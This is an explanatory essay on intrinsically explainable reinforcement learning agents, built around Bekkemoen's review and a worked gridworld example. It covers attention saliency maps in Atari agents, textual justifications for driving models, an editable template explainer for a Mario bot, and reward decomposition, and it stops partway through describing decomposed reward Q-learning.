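# How Intrinsically Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Convey Explanations: Generation, Representation and Inspection

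## Explainable agents and the three ways of conveying an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. These agents have beaten strong human players at Go, chess and poker. Many store what they have learned in a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent made a particular move.

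Some researchers in explainable reinforcement learning study finished agents from outside. Others alter the agent or the task before training so that people can understand the resulting agent more easily. These altered agents convey explanations in quite different ways. Some produce a picture or a sentence about each decision, others hold part of their knowledge in a form that people can read, and a few have a design that is easier for an analyst to examine. In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, Bekkemoen (2023) reviewed 189 studies and sorted them partly along these lines.

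### A small world with gold and a monster

Researchers often test ideas in a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues used one with gold, treasure, a cliff and a monster. Suppose the agent starts with the gold directly above it, the cliff directly below and a wall to the left. To the right, a corridor leads to the treasure, which the agent reaches on its fifth move. On the third move it has to pass the monster, which catches it one time in five. The agent gets a reward of 2 for reaching the gold, 10 for reaching the treasure, and -10 for falling off the cliff or being caught by the monster. Any of these outcomes ends the game, and every other move gives a reward of 0.

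The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the grid and the position of everything on it. An *action* is one of the four moves. When the agent acts, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives the agent's numerical reward. Bekkemoen calls these two functions the model. The model, the states, the actions and a discount factor make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

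The agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training is a search for a good policy, and "good" has an exact meaning. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, treasure on the fifth move is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, at the start. Bekkemoen lists several reasons for discounting, including that distant rewards are less certain and that people and animals prefer to get rewards soon. Discounting is also mathematically convenient because if γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds some maximum, the sum stays finite even when the game never ends.

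Luck affects the return, since the monster sometimes catches the agent and sometimes doesn't. So the agent maximises the expected return, the average over all the ways things could go. The *Q-value* applies this idea to single actions. It is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

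Under the policy that heads for the treasure, moving right from the start has a Q-value of 0.8 × 6.56 − 0.2 × 8.1, or about 3.63, where 8.1 is the discounted penalty for being caught by the monster. Moving up has a Q-value of 2, and moving down −10. Moving left bumps the agent into the wall and wastes a turn before it goes right, so that move has a Q-value of 0.9 × 3.63, or about 3.27. Moving right is best, and would remain so unless the monster caught the agent more than about 31% of the time.

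In a world this small, a person could write down every Q-value and see why the agent acts as it does. When the state is a video frame or the view from a car, there are too many states to list, so a neural network has to estimate the values or choose the actions directly.

Explaining the trained agent is harder than explaining a program that labels photographs. The first step to the right earns no reward. It is justified by the treasure five moves ahead, behind a monster, which an explanation of only the present moment would leave out. A high return also doesn't show what the agent has learned. One agent may have learned to go to the treasure and another simply to go right, and both would score 3.63 on this grid. If the treasure were moved elsewhere, only the first would find it. Bekkemoen makes the point more generally, arguing that people need explanations because the return an agent maximises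 in training leaves out much of what matters in use, such as whether the agent copes when conditions change.

### What the designer changes, and when

Bekkemoen divides the field into three families according to what happens to the agent and at what point.

An *interpretable agent* has a policy that people can read in full, because its designer chose a simple kind of function for the whole policy from the start instead of a neural network. Bekkemoen found 18 studies of this sort: four with if-then rules, four with mathematical expressions, four with formal logic, three with decision trees and three with short programs. The resulting policies can be very short. In mountain car, a standard exercise in controlling a cart on a slope, a method by Landajuela and colleagues produced the policy a = 0.62 / log(s₂), where a is the action and s₂ is one of the numbers that describe the state. For the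 gridworld, a two-line decision tree might be enough: if the treasure is fewer than nine moves away, go right, and otherwise take the gold.

These methods are difficult to scale. The studies in this family all used environments whose states consist of a few meaningful numbers or symbols. A tree for a hard task can grow too deep to follow, and image inputs don't provide ready-made features to use in the rules.

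*Intrinsic explainability* leaves the designer more freedom. The policy can still be a neural network, but before training the designer changes the agent, or its model of transitions and rewards, to make it easier for people to understand. One common change is to add an attention module, a network component that gives some parts of the input more weight than others and so produces a map of those parts with each decision. Another is to merge similar states, which leaves fewer situations to think about. Bekkemoen counts 61 studies that take this approach. Because the change comes before training, it affects how the agent learns and can improve or worsen its performance. Anyone with a trained agent must retrain it, or at least fine-tune it, to get the benefit.

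A *post hoc explanation* requires no change to the agent. The analyst waits until training is over and then extracts what they can, for instance by blurring parts of the image to see whether the agent's choice changes, or by training a small decision tree to imitate it. This is the largest family, with 112 studies. A company that is satisfied with the agent it has, and wants only to check it before deployment, has an obvious reason to prefer this route. In exchange the analyst usually needs a simulator or a store of recorded behaviour to work from. (The three figures add up to 191, because a few studies belong to more than one family.)

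The word "intrinsic" has two meanings in this literature. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes a common taxonomy in which it refers to agents that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees and programs. Bekkemoen calls those agents interpretable and uses "intrinsic" for a family he separated from what earlier reviews had called post hoc. For Bekkemoen, a neural network with a built-in attention module is a clear case of intrinsic explainability. It fits poorly into the common two-way taxonomy because the network is still opaque but the explanation no longer comes afterwards.

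### How Bekkemoen arrived at the counts

Bekkemoen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, searched five databases (the ACM Digital Library, DBLP, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Web of Science) for "reinforcement learning" combined with words such as "explainable", "interpretable", "transparent" and "black box". Nearly all the studies date from 2017 to July 2022. He chose 2017 because other reviews already covered the little work that existed before then. That year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, also launched a programme on explainable AI. He kept 136 studies after screening and added 53 more by following citations backwards and forwards from those.

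Bekkemoen kept only peer-reviewed work in English and excluded studies of several agents learning together. A study also had to be motivated by explainability, and this criterion matters most for interpreting the numbers. If an agent was readable only because its designers wanted it to generalise better or learn from less data, the study was left out. Bekkemoen says this is why interpretable agents look so scarce, so the figure of 18 does not show how many readable agents exist. The count of agents that break a task into subtasks presumably has the same limitation, because the technique is common in reinforcement learning and most people who use it have aims other than explanation.

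Bekkemoen selected all the studies, later rechecked whether they still met the criteria, and discussed doubtful ones with a third party. Rechecking one's own decisions catches mistakes, but it can't show whether another reader would have applied the criteria differently, and the distinction between a motive and a by-product is not sharp.

The counts are also dated, since they describe the field in mid-2022. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) already covers more than 250 papers. Bekkemoen's counts are still useful for comparing the sizes of his groups at that date, but differences of one or two studies between small groups are not meaningful.

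### Generation, representation and inspection

Bekkemoen also sorts studies by conveyance, the way in which an explanation reaches a person. He distinguishes three.

In *generation*, the agent produces the explanation as a separate object. This may be a saliency map (a picture that marks the parts of the input that mattered to a decision), a table of expected outcomes, or a sentence such as "the car stops because the light is red", which Bekkemoen takes from research on self-driving cars.

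In *representation*, some part of the agent or its task has a form that people can read, and that form is the explanation, so there is no extra object. An interpretable agent is the extreme case, since its entire policy is readable. Intrinsic methods make only the list of states, the division into subtasks, or the reward function readable, and everything else can remain a neural network.

Of the three ways, *inspection* gives a person the least ready-made explanation. The designer makes the agent easier to analyse, for example by using very few neurons, but a person must still analyse it and draw the conclusions. Dorsch and Moll (2025), reviewing research up to 2025, make a related distinction between explicit explanations and cues from which users must infer the reasoning themselves.

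Within the intrinsic family, generation accounts for 43 studies, representation for 16 and inspection for 3. These add up to 62 because one study is counted under two headings. The studies fall into ten subcategories, and each would give a person something different when applied to the gridworld agent at its starting square.

| Conveyance | Subcategory | Studies | What a person would get from the gridworld agent |
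|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Feature importance | 16 | A picture of the grid with the treasure and the monster highlighted |
| Generation | Expected outcome | 10 | A breakdown of each move's value: for "right", treasure +5.25 and monster −1.62; for "up", gold +2 |
| Generation | Intended behaviour | 5 | An announcement that the next five moves are all to the right |
| Generation | Textual justification | 4 | A sentence: "Moving right because the treasure is worth the risk" |
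| Generation | Important states and transitions | 4 | A few selected moments from training, such as the step past the monster |
| Generation | Generative modelling | 4 | An altered grid, with the treasure further off, on which the agent takes the gold |
| Representation | Task decomposition | 8 | A short plan with named parts: get past the monster, then reach the treasure |
| Representation | Reward function | 5 | The list of payments: gold 2, treasure 10, cliff −10, monster −10 |
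| Representation | State abstraction | 3 | A handful of regions in place of single squares, such as "before the monster" and "past the monster" |
| Inspection | Exploratory analysis | 3 | A small network whose activity an analyst can plot as the agent nears the monster |

Representation and inspection can look alike, because in both the person studies the agent and receives no message from it. They differ in whether the person can understand the material as it stands. Someone reading the list of regions finds "past the monster" with "go right" beside it and understands it immediately. The small network is made up of numbers, so the person has to form a hypothesis about a neuron and test it before learning anything. The boundary is not sharp, though. Bekkemoen concedes that merging states does not address explainability directly and only makes the agent easier to interpret, and one might say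 nearly the same of a small network.

Bekkemoen applies the same three headings to post hoc work and counts 52 studies of generation, 42 of representation and 22 of inspection. Inspection is fairly common there but almost absent from intrinsic methods, probably because an analyst willing to put in the work can inspect any trained agent. Redesigning the agent first takes a lot of effort, and the result still needs interpreting.

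### The questions people ask

An explanation answers someone's question, and people ask different questions about the same agent. Bekkemoen uses six types of question from earlier research on explanation in computing. He links most of the ten subcategories to at least one of these types.

| Question | Put to the gridworld agent | Subcategories that address it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the agent work? | How does it behave across the whole grid? | Important states and transitions; state abstraction |
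| What did it do, or what will it do? | Where is it heading next? | Intended behaviour; important states and transitions |
| Why did it do that? | Why did it go right? | Feature importance; textual justification; expected outcome; task decomposition, for the larger steps only |
| Why did it not do something else? | Why did it not take the gold? | Textual justification; expected outcome; generative modelling |
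| What would it do if something were different? | What if the treasure were ten squares further away? | Generative modelling |
| How can I get it to do something else? | What would have to change for it to take the gold? | Generative modelling |

Answering a "what if" question means finding the action that would follow from a given change, while answering a "how to" question means finding a change that would lead to a given action. On this grid, for an agent with accurate Q-values, the smallest move of the treasure that works as a "how to" answer is four squares further down the corridor, which lowers the value of going right to about 1.82, below the gold's reward of 2.

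Reward functions and exploratory analysis fit the scheme less neatly. A readable reward function shows what the agent is rewarded for, and Bekkemoen sees it as mainly useful for letting people change the rewards and thereby the agent's behaviour. Exploratory analysis is open-ended, and the questions it can answer depend on what the analyst thinks to look for.

Two explanations can answer the same question but contain very different information. The answer to "Why did it go right?" might be a picture with the treasure highlighted, or the figures +5.25 and −1.62. Only the figures indicate what the agent can expect to happen. Besides the six questions, Bekkemoen therefore records whether an explanation covers the short-term and long-term consequences of an action, and whether it uses the model of transitions and rewards. To explain why an action makes sense in the long run, he recommends methods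 that predict outcomes and considers feature importance unsuitable.

A person can read all of an interpretable agent's rules and still know very little about what they are for. According to Bekkemoen, a decision tree can answer five of the six questions, all but "what", because a person can trace any path through it. But a policy only has to map the current state to an action. A branch that reads "in the corridor, go right" describes exactly what the agent does, and it need not mention the treasure at the end.

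### One decision before training

No subcategory in the table covers all six questions, and the designer of an intrinsically explainable agent has to choose before training begins. The three ways of conveying an explanation are therefore competing choices about what to build into the agent so that somebody can understand it later.

Generation gives a person a finished explanation of the decision in front of them, so they don't need to study the agent. Representation lets a person read something the agent actually learns or works with, so the explanation is more likely to match the decision, a property researchers call faithfulness. Inspection doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which question will matter, so an analyst may find something that no ready-made explanation would have included.

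Some designers combine generation, representation and inspection, but each requires work from different people. With generation, the designer does most of the work and may need to collect human-written sentences or engineer the features used to describe outcomes. With inspection, the work falls on the analyst, who needs time and technical knowledge. Representation is somewhere in between, and how much it helps depends largely on whether the readable part stays small, such as three regions of a grid rather than three thousand.

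The counts of 43, 16 and 3 don't show which answer is best. Feature importance is the most studied approach in the review, with 41 entries across intrinsic and post hoc work. Bekkemoen observes that many methods in the field, including saliency maps, come from supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind image recognition, and explain an action only by its immediate context. With techniques already available from image recognition, researchers would have written many papers on saliency maps whether or not the maps helped anyone understand an agent.

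## Generated explanations: saliency maps and sentences

Generation gives a person a finished picture or sentence. Post hoc methods can do this too, so the reason to alter the agent beforehand is where the explanation comes from. A post hoc analyst who blurs parts of the screen infers from outside the agent what mattered. An agent with a built-in attention module acts on a weighted version of the screen, and the saliency map shows those weights. Bekkemoen adds that the computation that picks the action also produces the map, so the map takes little extra computing power.

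It would be hard to improve on an explanation that needs no interpretation and comes from a component that takes part in the decision. For years, researchers mostly achieved only one of these properties at a time. Attention maps come from the decision process, but the viewer has to interpret them. Sentences are easier to understand, but the early networks that wrote them had no influence on the agent's action.

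### How attention works

A network with attention computes two lists of numbers for each region of an image: a key, which it uses for matching, and a value, which holds the information it may pass on. It also computes a query, a list the same length as each key, which represents what is currently relevant. The network then takes four steps.

1. The network multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives every region a score.
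2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. A region's weight is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all regions, so the weights add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each region's value by the region's weight.
4. It adds up the results and passes on only this sum, the answer.

In a simplified example with three regions of the gridworld, the first number in each key stands for danger and the second for reward. In a real network, training sets these numbers, and they rarely have such clear meanings. In each value, the first number is how many squares to the right the region lies, and the second is 1 if the region is dangerous and 0 if not. The query (2, 0) is then a search for danger.

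| Region | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | (3, 1) |
| Cliff | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| Treasure | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 0) |

The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The answer is 0.665 × (3, 1) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (5, 0), or about (2.45, 0.91). A saliency map of this step would show the monster's square brightly, the cliff dimly and the treasure hardly at all.

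The rest of the network receives only this blend, and nothing on the grid lies 2.45 squares to the right. With a larger query, (6, 0), the weights become 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and the answer is (2.86, 1.00), nearly the monster's own value. A map with one sharp bright spot is therefore easier to interpret than a hazy one, because almost all the information came from that spot.

Every step is differentiable, so the reward-based training that adjusts the rest of the network also adjusts the queries, keys and values. Nobody therefore has to label the important regions.

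### Attention in Atari agents

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari-playing agent that receives information from the screen only through attention. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, reduces each frame to a grid of 27 by 20 locations, each with a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120 numbers. An LSTM, a network with a memory, computes four queries for each frame from its state after the previous frame. The queries therefore depend on the game so far but not on the current frame, which affects only the answers. The LSTM picks the action using the four answers, the queries themselves, and the last action and reward.

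Summing values over the whole grid discards their locations. Mott and colleagues therefore attach 64 fixed numbers to every key and value to encode its position. If one location dominates an answer, the answer also encodes that location's position. The agent reduces a frame of 100,800 numbers to four answers of 184 numbers each, and the screen can affect the action only through this bottleneck.

A researcher can also use the extra numbers to split a query into two parts. Eight of its entries match the content of a location ("what") and 64 match its position ("where"), and the score is the sum of the two contributions. Bekkemoen describes the result as two saliency maps, but Mott and colleagues draw a single coloured map. Red marks locations where content contributed more to the score, blue where position did, and white where the two contributed about equally. In the racing game Enduro, one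 query scans the horizon for cars, and its map turns red as it begins to track them. Another query's map stays mostly blue and covers the road just ahead of the player's car, regardless of what is there.

Bright spots also appear on empty ground in other games. In Space Invaders, the agent keeps one on each side of its ship, and when a bullet crosses a spot, the ship moves the other way. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires. They argue that older saliency methods, which disturb part of the image and measure how the policy changes, can't reveal when a decision depends on something being absent.

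These descriptions come from people watching videos, so the researchers also tested whether the bright regions matter. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they pasted a fish into the picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the submarine turned and fired. The shot could not hit the fish, which existed only in the picture, so the agent turned back and fired again. In another test, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero. Across four games, the agent scored between 88% and 116% of its original score, and none of the changes was much larger than the statistical error, so the dim regions evidently contributed little. It is less certain where the information in a bright region came from, because the earlier layers have already mixed each location with its neighbours and with previous frames.

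On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, the agent's median score over 57 games was 407.1%, against 284.5% for a feedforward network without attention and 45.0% for the same network with an LSTM on top. The means were 1649.0%, 1479.5% and 1222.0%, respectively. Bekkemoen cites the result as an example of an intrinsic method that improves performance. However, the attention agent beat the feedforward network on 26 games, lost to it on 26 and tied on 5. It scored 546.5% on Seaquest, against 8.5% for the feedforward network, but only 12.3% on Chopper Command, against 5885.2%. The higher median therefore doesn't show that attention will help on a particular task.

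Even the results for single games are shaky. Mott and colleagues compared their agent on seven games with versions whose queries did not come from the LSTM. The median score fell from 541.1% to about 275% with these versions, which suggests that the memory-driven queries account for much of the agent's performance. But in that comparison the original agent scored 28.2% on Seaquest, about a twentieth of its score in the main table.

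Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, aimed to add saliency without losing performance. They inserted a small module into a well-known Atari network, between the convolutional layers and the layers that choose the action. The module assigns each location a weight and multiplies the location's features by it, but doesn't sum the results across locations. It also replaces softmax with SoftPlus, ln(1 + eˣ), whose outputs are positive but need not sum to 1.

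They built two versions. The Sparse version keeps the original convolutional layers, whose units each respond to a large patch of the screen, so its maps are coarse. The Dense version has new layers whose units respond to small patches, so its maps are crisp, but it fits into memory only if the module sums over locations. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

| Game | Original network | Sparse version | Dense version |
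|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The Sparse version does about as well as the original. It appears to do much better in Space Invaders, but its score there has a standard deviation of 13,230. The Dense version does worse in five of the six games, and the summing seems to be a large part of the reason. When Nikulin and colleagues added a sum to the Sparse version, its score fell by half in BeamRider and by more than half in Enduro. They had not attached position numbers like those Mott and colleagues used, and they suggest that the lost positions explain the drop.

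So only the coarse maps come without a loss in performance. A dim patch on the Sparse version's map is also weaker evidence that the agent ignored something than a dim patch on a map from Mott and colleagues. The Sparse version keeps the locations separate, so later layers have separate connections to each one and can amplify a location that the module has turned down.

Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with recordings of where people looked while playing. They report that every model beat chance and none was clearly the best. But in their results, the Dense version scored below zero in both Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders on a measure where chance is zero. A low score may not be a fault, because an agent can play well by relying on different parts of the screen from a person, and an accurate map of its strategy would then match human gaze badly.

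### Where, but often not what

Bekkemoen's main complaint about saliency maps is that a bright patch over a car, for example, doesn't show whether the agent responded to the car, its colour or its edges. Mott and colleagues' colouring helps a little, because red means that something about the content mattered, but it doesn't identify what. Bekkemoen also cites evidence that people often fail to notice when a model relies on an irrelevant cue, even if the map shows it.

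Viewers have to infer the agent's reasons from a saliency map. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, Nikulin and colleagues saw the Dense version's attention settle on the end of a tunnel through the bricks, and took this as a sign that the agent valued shooting through it. The Sparse version's attention stayed on the upper part of the screen after the agent had destroyed bricks there. They suggested that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and simply aimed where it had already hit. Either interpretation may be right, but the maps alone can't confirm it.

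*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on saliency in trained agents, reports that studies of saliency maps usually examine one agent in a few states, by eye. It identifies only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically and quantitatively.

Newer work uses built-in attention more as an engineering tool. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) trains agents to mask out most of their input so that they cope better with unfamiliar levels, and their attention maps help to diagnose failures. In a game of dodgeball, an ordinary attention agent attended to distant enemies and parts of the level's structure, while the sparsely masked agent attended only to its own surroundings. An intermediate design's attention looked sensible on a training level, but on a new level part of it fell on areas with no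 apparent meaning. The researchers took this to mean that the masking had failed to generalise.

Attention is also now a routine component of large networks, where a single map is much less informative than one from a four-query bottleneck. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines an agent for a strategy game in which each player has to find the opponent's hidden general. The network has 56 attention heads, units that each compute their own set of weights. Most had no clear interpretation, but one did. At the start, its attention formed a wide band around the agent's own position, consistent with a rule that generals start at least 17 steps apart. It narrowed to about a third of the map after first contact with the enemy, and settled on the general's location once the general came into view. The researchers found this head by ranking all 56 by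 how much attention they gave to the general's location. This is closer to inspection than to generation, because the agent supplies 56 maps and a person has to find the one worth looking at.

### From a map to a sentence

A sentence can name what mattered in a decision. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) presents a driving model that produces both a map and a sentence, such as "because the light is red". The controller learned by imitating human drivers rather than from rewards, so it is not strictly a reinforcement learning agent, but Bekkemoen includes it in his review.

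The controller divides the view from a dashboard camera into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, assigns each region a softmax weight, and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the weighted sum. Training minimises the squared errors of the two predictions plus a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. A stronger penalty gives sharper maps but worse driving. The average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² with no penalty, 2.68 with the penalty set at 100, and 5.02 with it set at 1,000. Two of the three models in the human evaluation used a penalty of 100.

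A separate network writes the sentence. It receives features of the video and the controller's two predictions, and it produces a description ("the car slows down") followed by a reason. The difficulty is to make the reason refer to what the controller used and not just to anything plausible in the scene. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of tying the networks together. In strong alignment, the text network works directly from the regions as the controller has weighted them. In weak alignment, it computes its own weights but pays a penalty for departing from the controller's:

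penalty = λ × Σ αᶜ (log αᶜ − log αʲ)

Here αᶜ is the controller's weight for a region, αʲ is the text network's weight, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all regions and then over all frames. If the controller had the weights from the gridworld example, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a text network with the same weights would have no penalty. The penalty would be 0.27λ for a network that spread its attention evenly, and 1.90λ for one that put 0.9 on the treasure and 0.05 on each of the others, mostly because it gave the monster too little weight. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also trained a version that doesn't tie the two sets of weights together, which they call rationalization.

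In one clip the controller attended to a slow car in front. The aligned networks gave that car as the reason, while the untied network wrote that the car was turning right. Kim and colleagues hoped for this effect of alignment, but it barely showed in the human evaluation. Three judges rated explanations for 250 clips, and an explanation passed if at least two judged it correct. The pass rate was 66.0% for weak alignment, 64.0% for rationalization, which has no alignment, and 62.4% for strong alignment. Weak alignment led rationalization by five clips, too few to mean much.

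The judges could tell whether a reason suited the scene, but not really whether it was the controller's own reason, and a network that isn't tied to the controller can still be good at producing reasons that suit the scene. The aligned versions had a clearer advantage when their sentences were compared automatically with human-written ones, but this test has the same weakness, because the people who wrote those sentences had never seen the controller drive.

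Training the text network requires human-written explanations, which are expensive to collect. Kim and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who knew US driving rules, showed them videos of people driving, and asked them to imagine themselves as driving instructors. For every action, the workers marked the start and end times and wrote separately what the driver did and why. The resulting dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 videos, 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions. The text network was therefore trained on onlookers' guesses about human drivers but used to explain the controller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect human explanations of what the controller was actually doing.

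The order of training also prevents the sentences from affecting how the car drives. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, froze it, and then trained the text network. The controller uses the attention map to drive, but removing the text network would not change the car's driving.

### Templates and repair

Templates don't require annotators. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. The bot fills in fixed sentences with facts about its policy, and players can edit those sentences to change how it plays.

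A player can pause the game and ask why the bot chose an action or why it did not choose another. The system collects states with a similar value to the current one and reports the two features that occur most often with the chosen action, such as the distance to the nearest enemy. It also reports how likely the action is to end badly, from "impossible" to "certain". To identify the bot's immediate goal, it simulates the next two seconds of play and checks which kind of reward accumulates most. For a "why not" question, it also describes a change to the situation that would have led the bot to take the other action.

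One bug made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him. According to the explanation, running right was certainly safe and the goal was to make progress. A player who reads this can see that the bot has misjudged the danger, and can use menus to replace the action with "jump right" and the goal with "kill an enemy". The system then builds a small practice environment from the features the player selected and rewards the bot only for reaching the goal. The bot begins each attempt with the suggested action, then mixes its old policy with random moves, using more random moves after every failure. Once it has reached the goal three times, the system copies the new behaviour into all matching states. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

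Arzate Cruz and Igarashi gave 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning a level with three such bugs. Twelve got the bot to the end of the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three bugs took 24.67 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers trained eight new bots with redesigned rewards, and training each one took three to seven hours. Two of these bots fixed none of the bugs, and the other six fixed all but the one with the coins.

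These results are better evidence of usefulness than plausibility ratings, because a player who misunderstood the bot would have struggled to repair it. But no group had the editing menus without the explanations, so the study can't separate the value of the explanations from the value of a quick way to retrain the bot. Most participants also had a background in computer science.

The templates reduce the need for annotation, but someone has to define the features in advance, such as whether a cliff is near or whether an enemy is one, two or three steps away. Participants who couldn't make the changes they wanted were limited by this list. Language models now let users ask free-form questions instead of fixed ones. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim from the driving study) uses five language models to interpret a user's question about a trained agent, choose a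 suitable explanation tool and put the result into words. However, the method is post hoc, so the language models have no part in the agent's decisions.

### Text before the action

The biggest change since Bekkemoen's review is that some driving models now write their reasons first and then plan the movement from them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, presents a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and produces both text and movement. The model generates a short chain of reasoning, which is one of the inputs to the component that plans the next six seconds of driving. Training begins with imitation and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards good reasoning and agreement between the text and the planned path.

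On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The text in Kim and colleagues' model could not have had this effect. A model that writes its explanation before planning a path can in principle provide both a finished answer and an explanation that influences the decision. Whether the path depends on the meaning of the text is a separate question. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests this by altering the text and checking whether the path changes with it.

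Annotation has also become cheaper, though human-written data is still used. *X-Blocks* (2026) uses BDD-X and calls it a benchmark. For training at scale, *Alpamayo-R1* combines automatic labelling with human checks. It criticises earlier datasets for giving vague reasons such as "sunny weather", and for letting labellers watch the whole clip, so that an explanation could refer to events that had not happened yet. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses software to identify a car's actions from driving logs, proposes several possible reasons from the scene and keeps the one that fits best. Outside driving, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) cites the expense of human annotation in fields such as lending, and trains a model to produce decisions and explanations jointly, without any labelled explanations.

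Software that infers a reason from recorded behaviour is still explaining a driver from outside, as the Mechanical Turk workers did. Reinforcement learning can then make the text match the model's own movements more closely, but only in the respects that the reward measures. *WorkDrive* (2026), on driving through roadworks, rewards a model when the manoeuvre described in its text matches the direction in which its planned path curves. If the text gives traffic cones as the reason for moving left, the model receives this reward when its planned path curves left, whether or not the cones influenced the plan.

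Text also takes time to generate, and a moving car must react quickly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, judges long written reasoning too slow for real-time use. *Alpamayo-R1*, which generates short, structured text, reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) replaces the text with codes for possible movements and their predicted results. These codes also contribute to the decision, but a passenger could not read them.

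## Generated explanations: expected outcomes, plans and altered situations

A saliency map or a sentence such as "because the light is red" leaves out the later consequences that often justify an agent's action. According to Bekkemoen, explanation methods from supervised learning also leave out the goal the rewards define and the effect of changing the starting states or transitions.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate from psychology that around 70% of everyday explanations of people's behaviour refer to their intentions.

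A Q-value is a kind of forecast, but it is a single number that very different futures can produce. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give the example of a racing car, which may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the Q-value doesn't show which.

### Dividing the reward

Designers often build a reward function by adding up several kinds of reward. OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2, for instance, learned from a sum of more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Normally the agent receives only the total. In reward decomposition it receives a separate figure for each type of reward, c:

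R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the Q-value divides in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the discounted amount of reward type c that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To compare two actions, the program subtracts one set of components from the other:

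Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

For the gridworld agent at its starting square, the comparison between going right and going up looks like this.

| Reward type | Right | Up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | +5.25 | 0 | +5.25 |
| Gold | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Monster | −1.62 | 0 | −1.62 |
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +3.63 | +2 | +1.63 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. It shows both why the agent chose right and why it did not choose up, including the reasons against its choice. Later methods, such as one by Saldiran and colleagues that Saulières describes, also attach weights to the components to show their relative importance.

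### Training the components together

The components are useful only if they describe the policy the agent actually follows. Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which other researchers had introduced to speed up learning, does not meet this condition because it trains each component separately, as if the agent's only aim were to maximise that type of reward.

In the gridworld, this method would credit "right" with 5.25 for the treasure. It would add nothing for the monster, because an agent whose only aim was to avoid the monster would turn back in time. It would add a discounted 1.62 for the gold, because an agent whose only aim was gold would turn back immediately and reach it on the third move. No single course of action could achieve the total of 6.87, which is nearly twice the true value of 3.63.

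Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this with decomposed reward Q-learning. After the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program takes two steps.

1. It adds up the components for every action available in s′ and finds the action a⁺ with the highest total.
2. It moves each component Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received.

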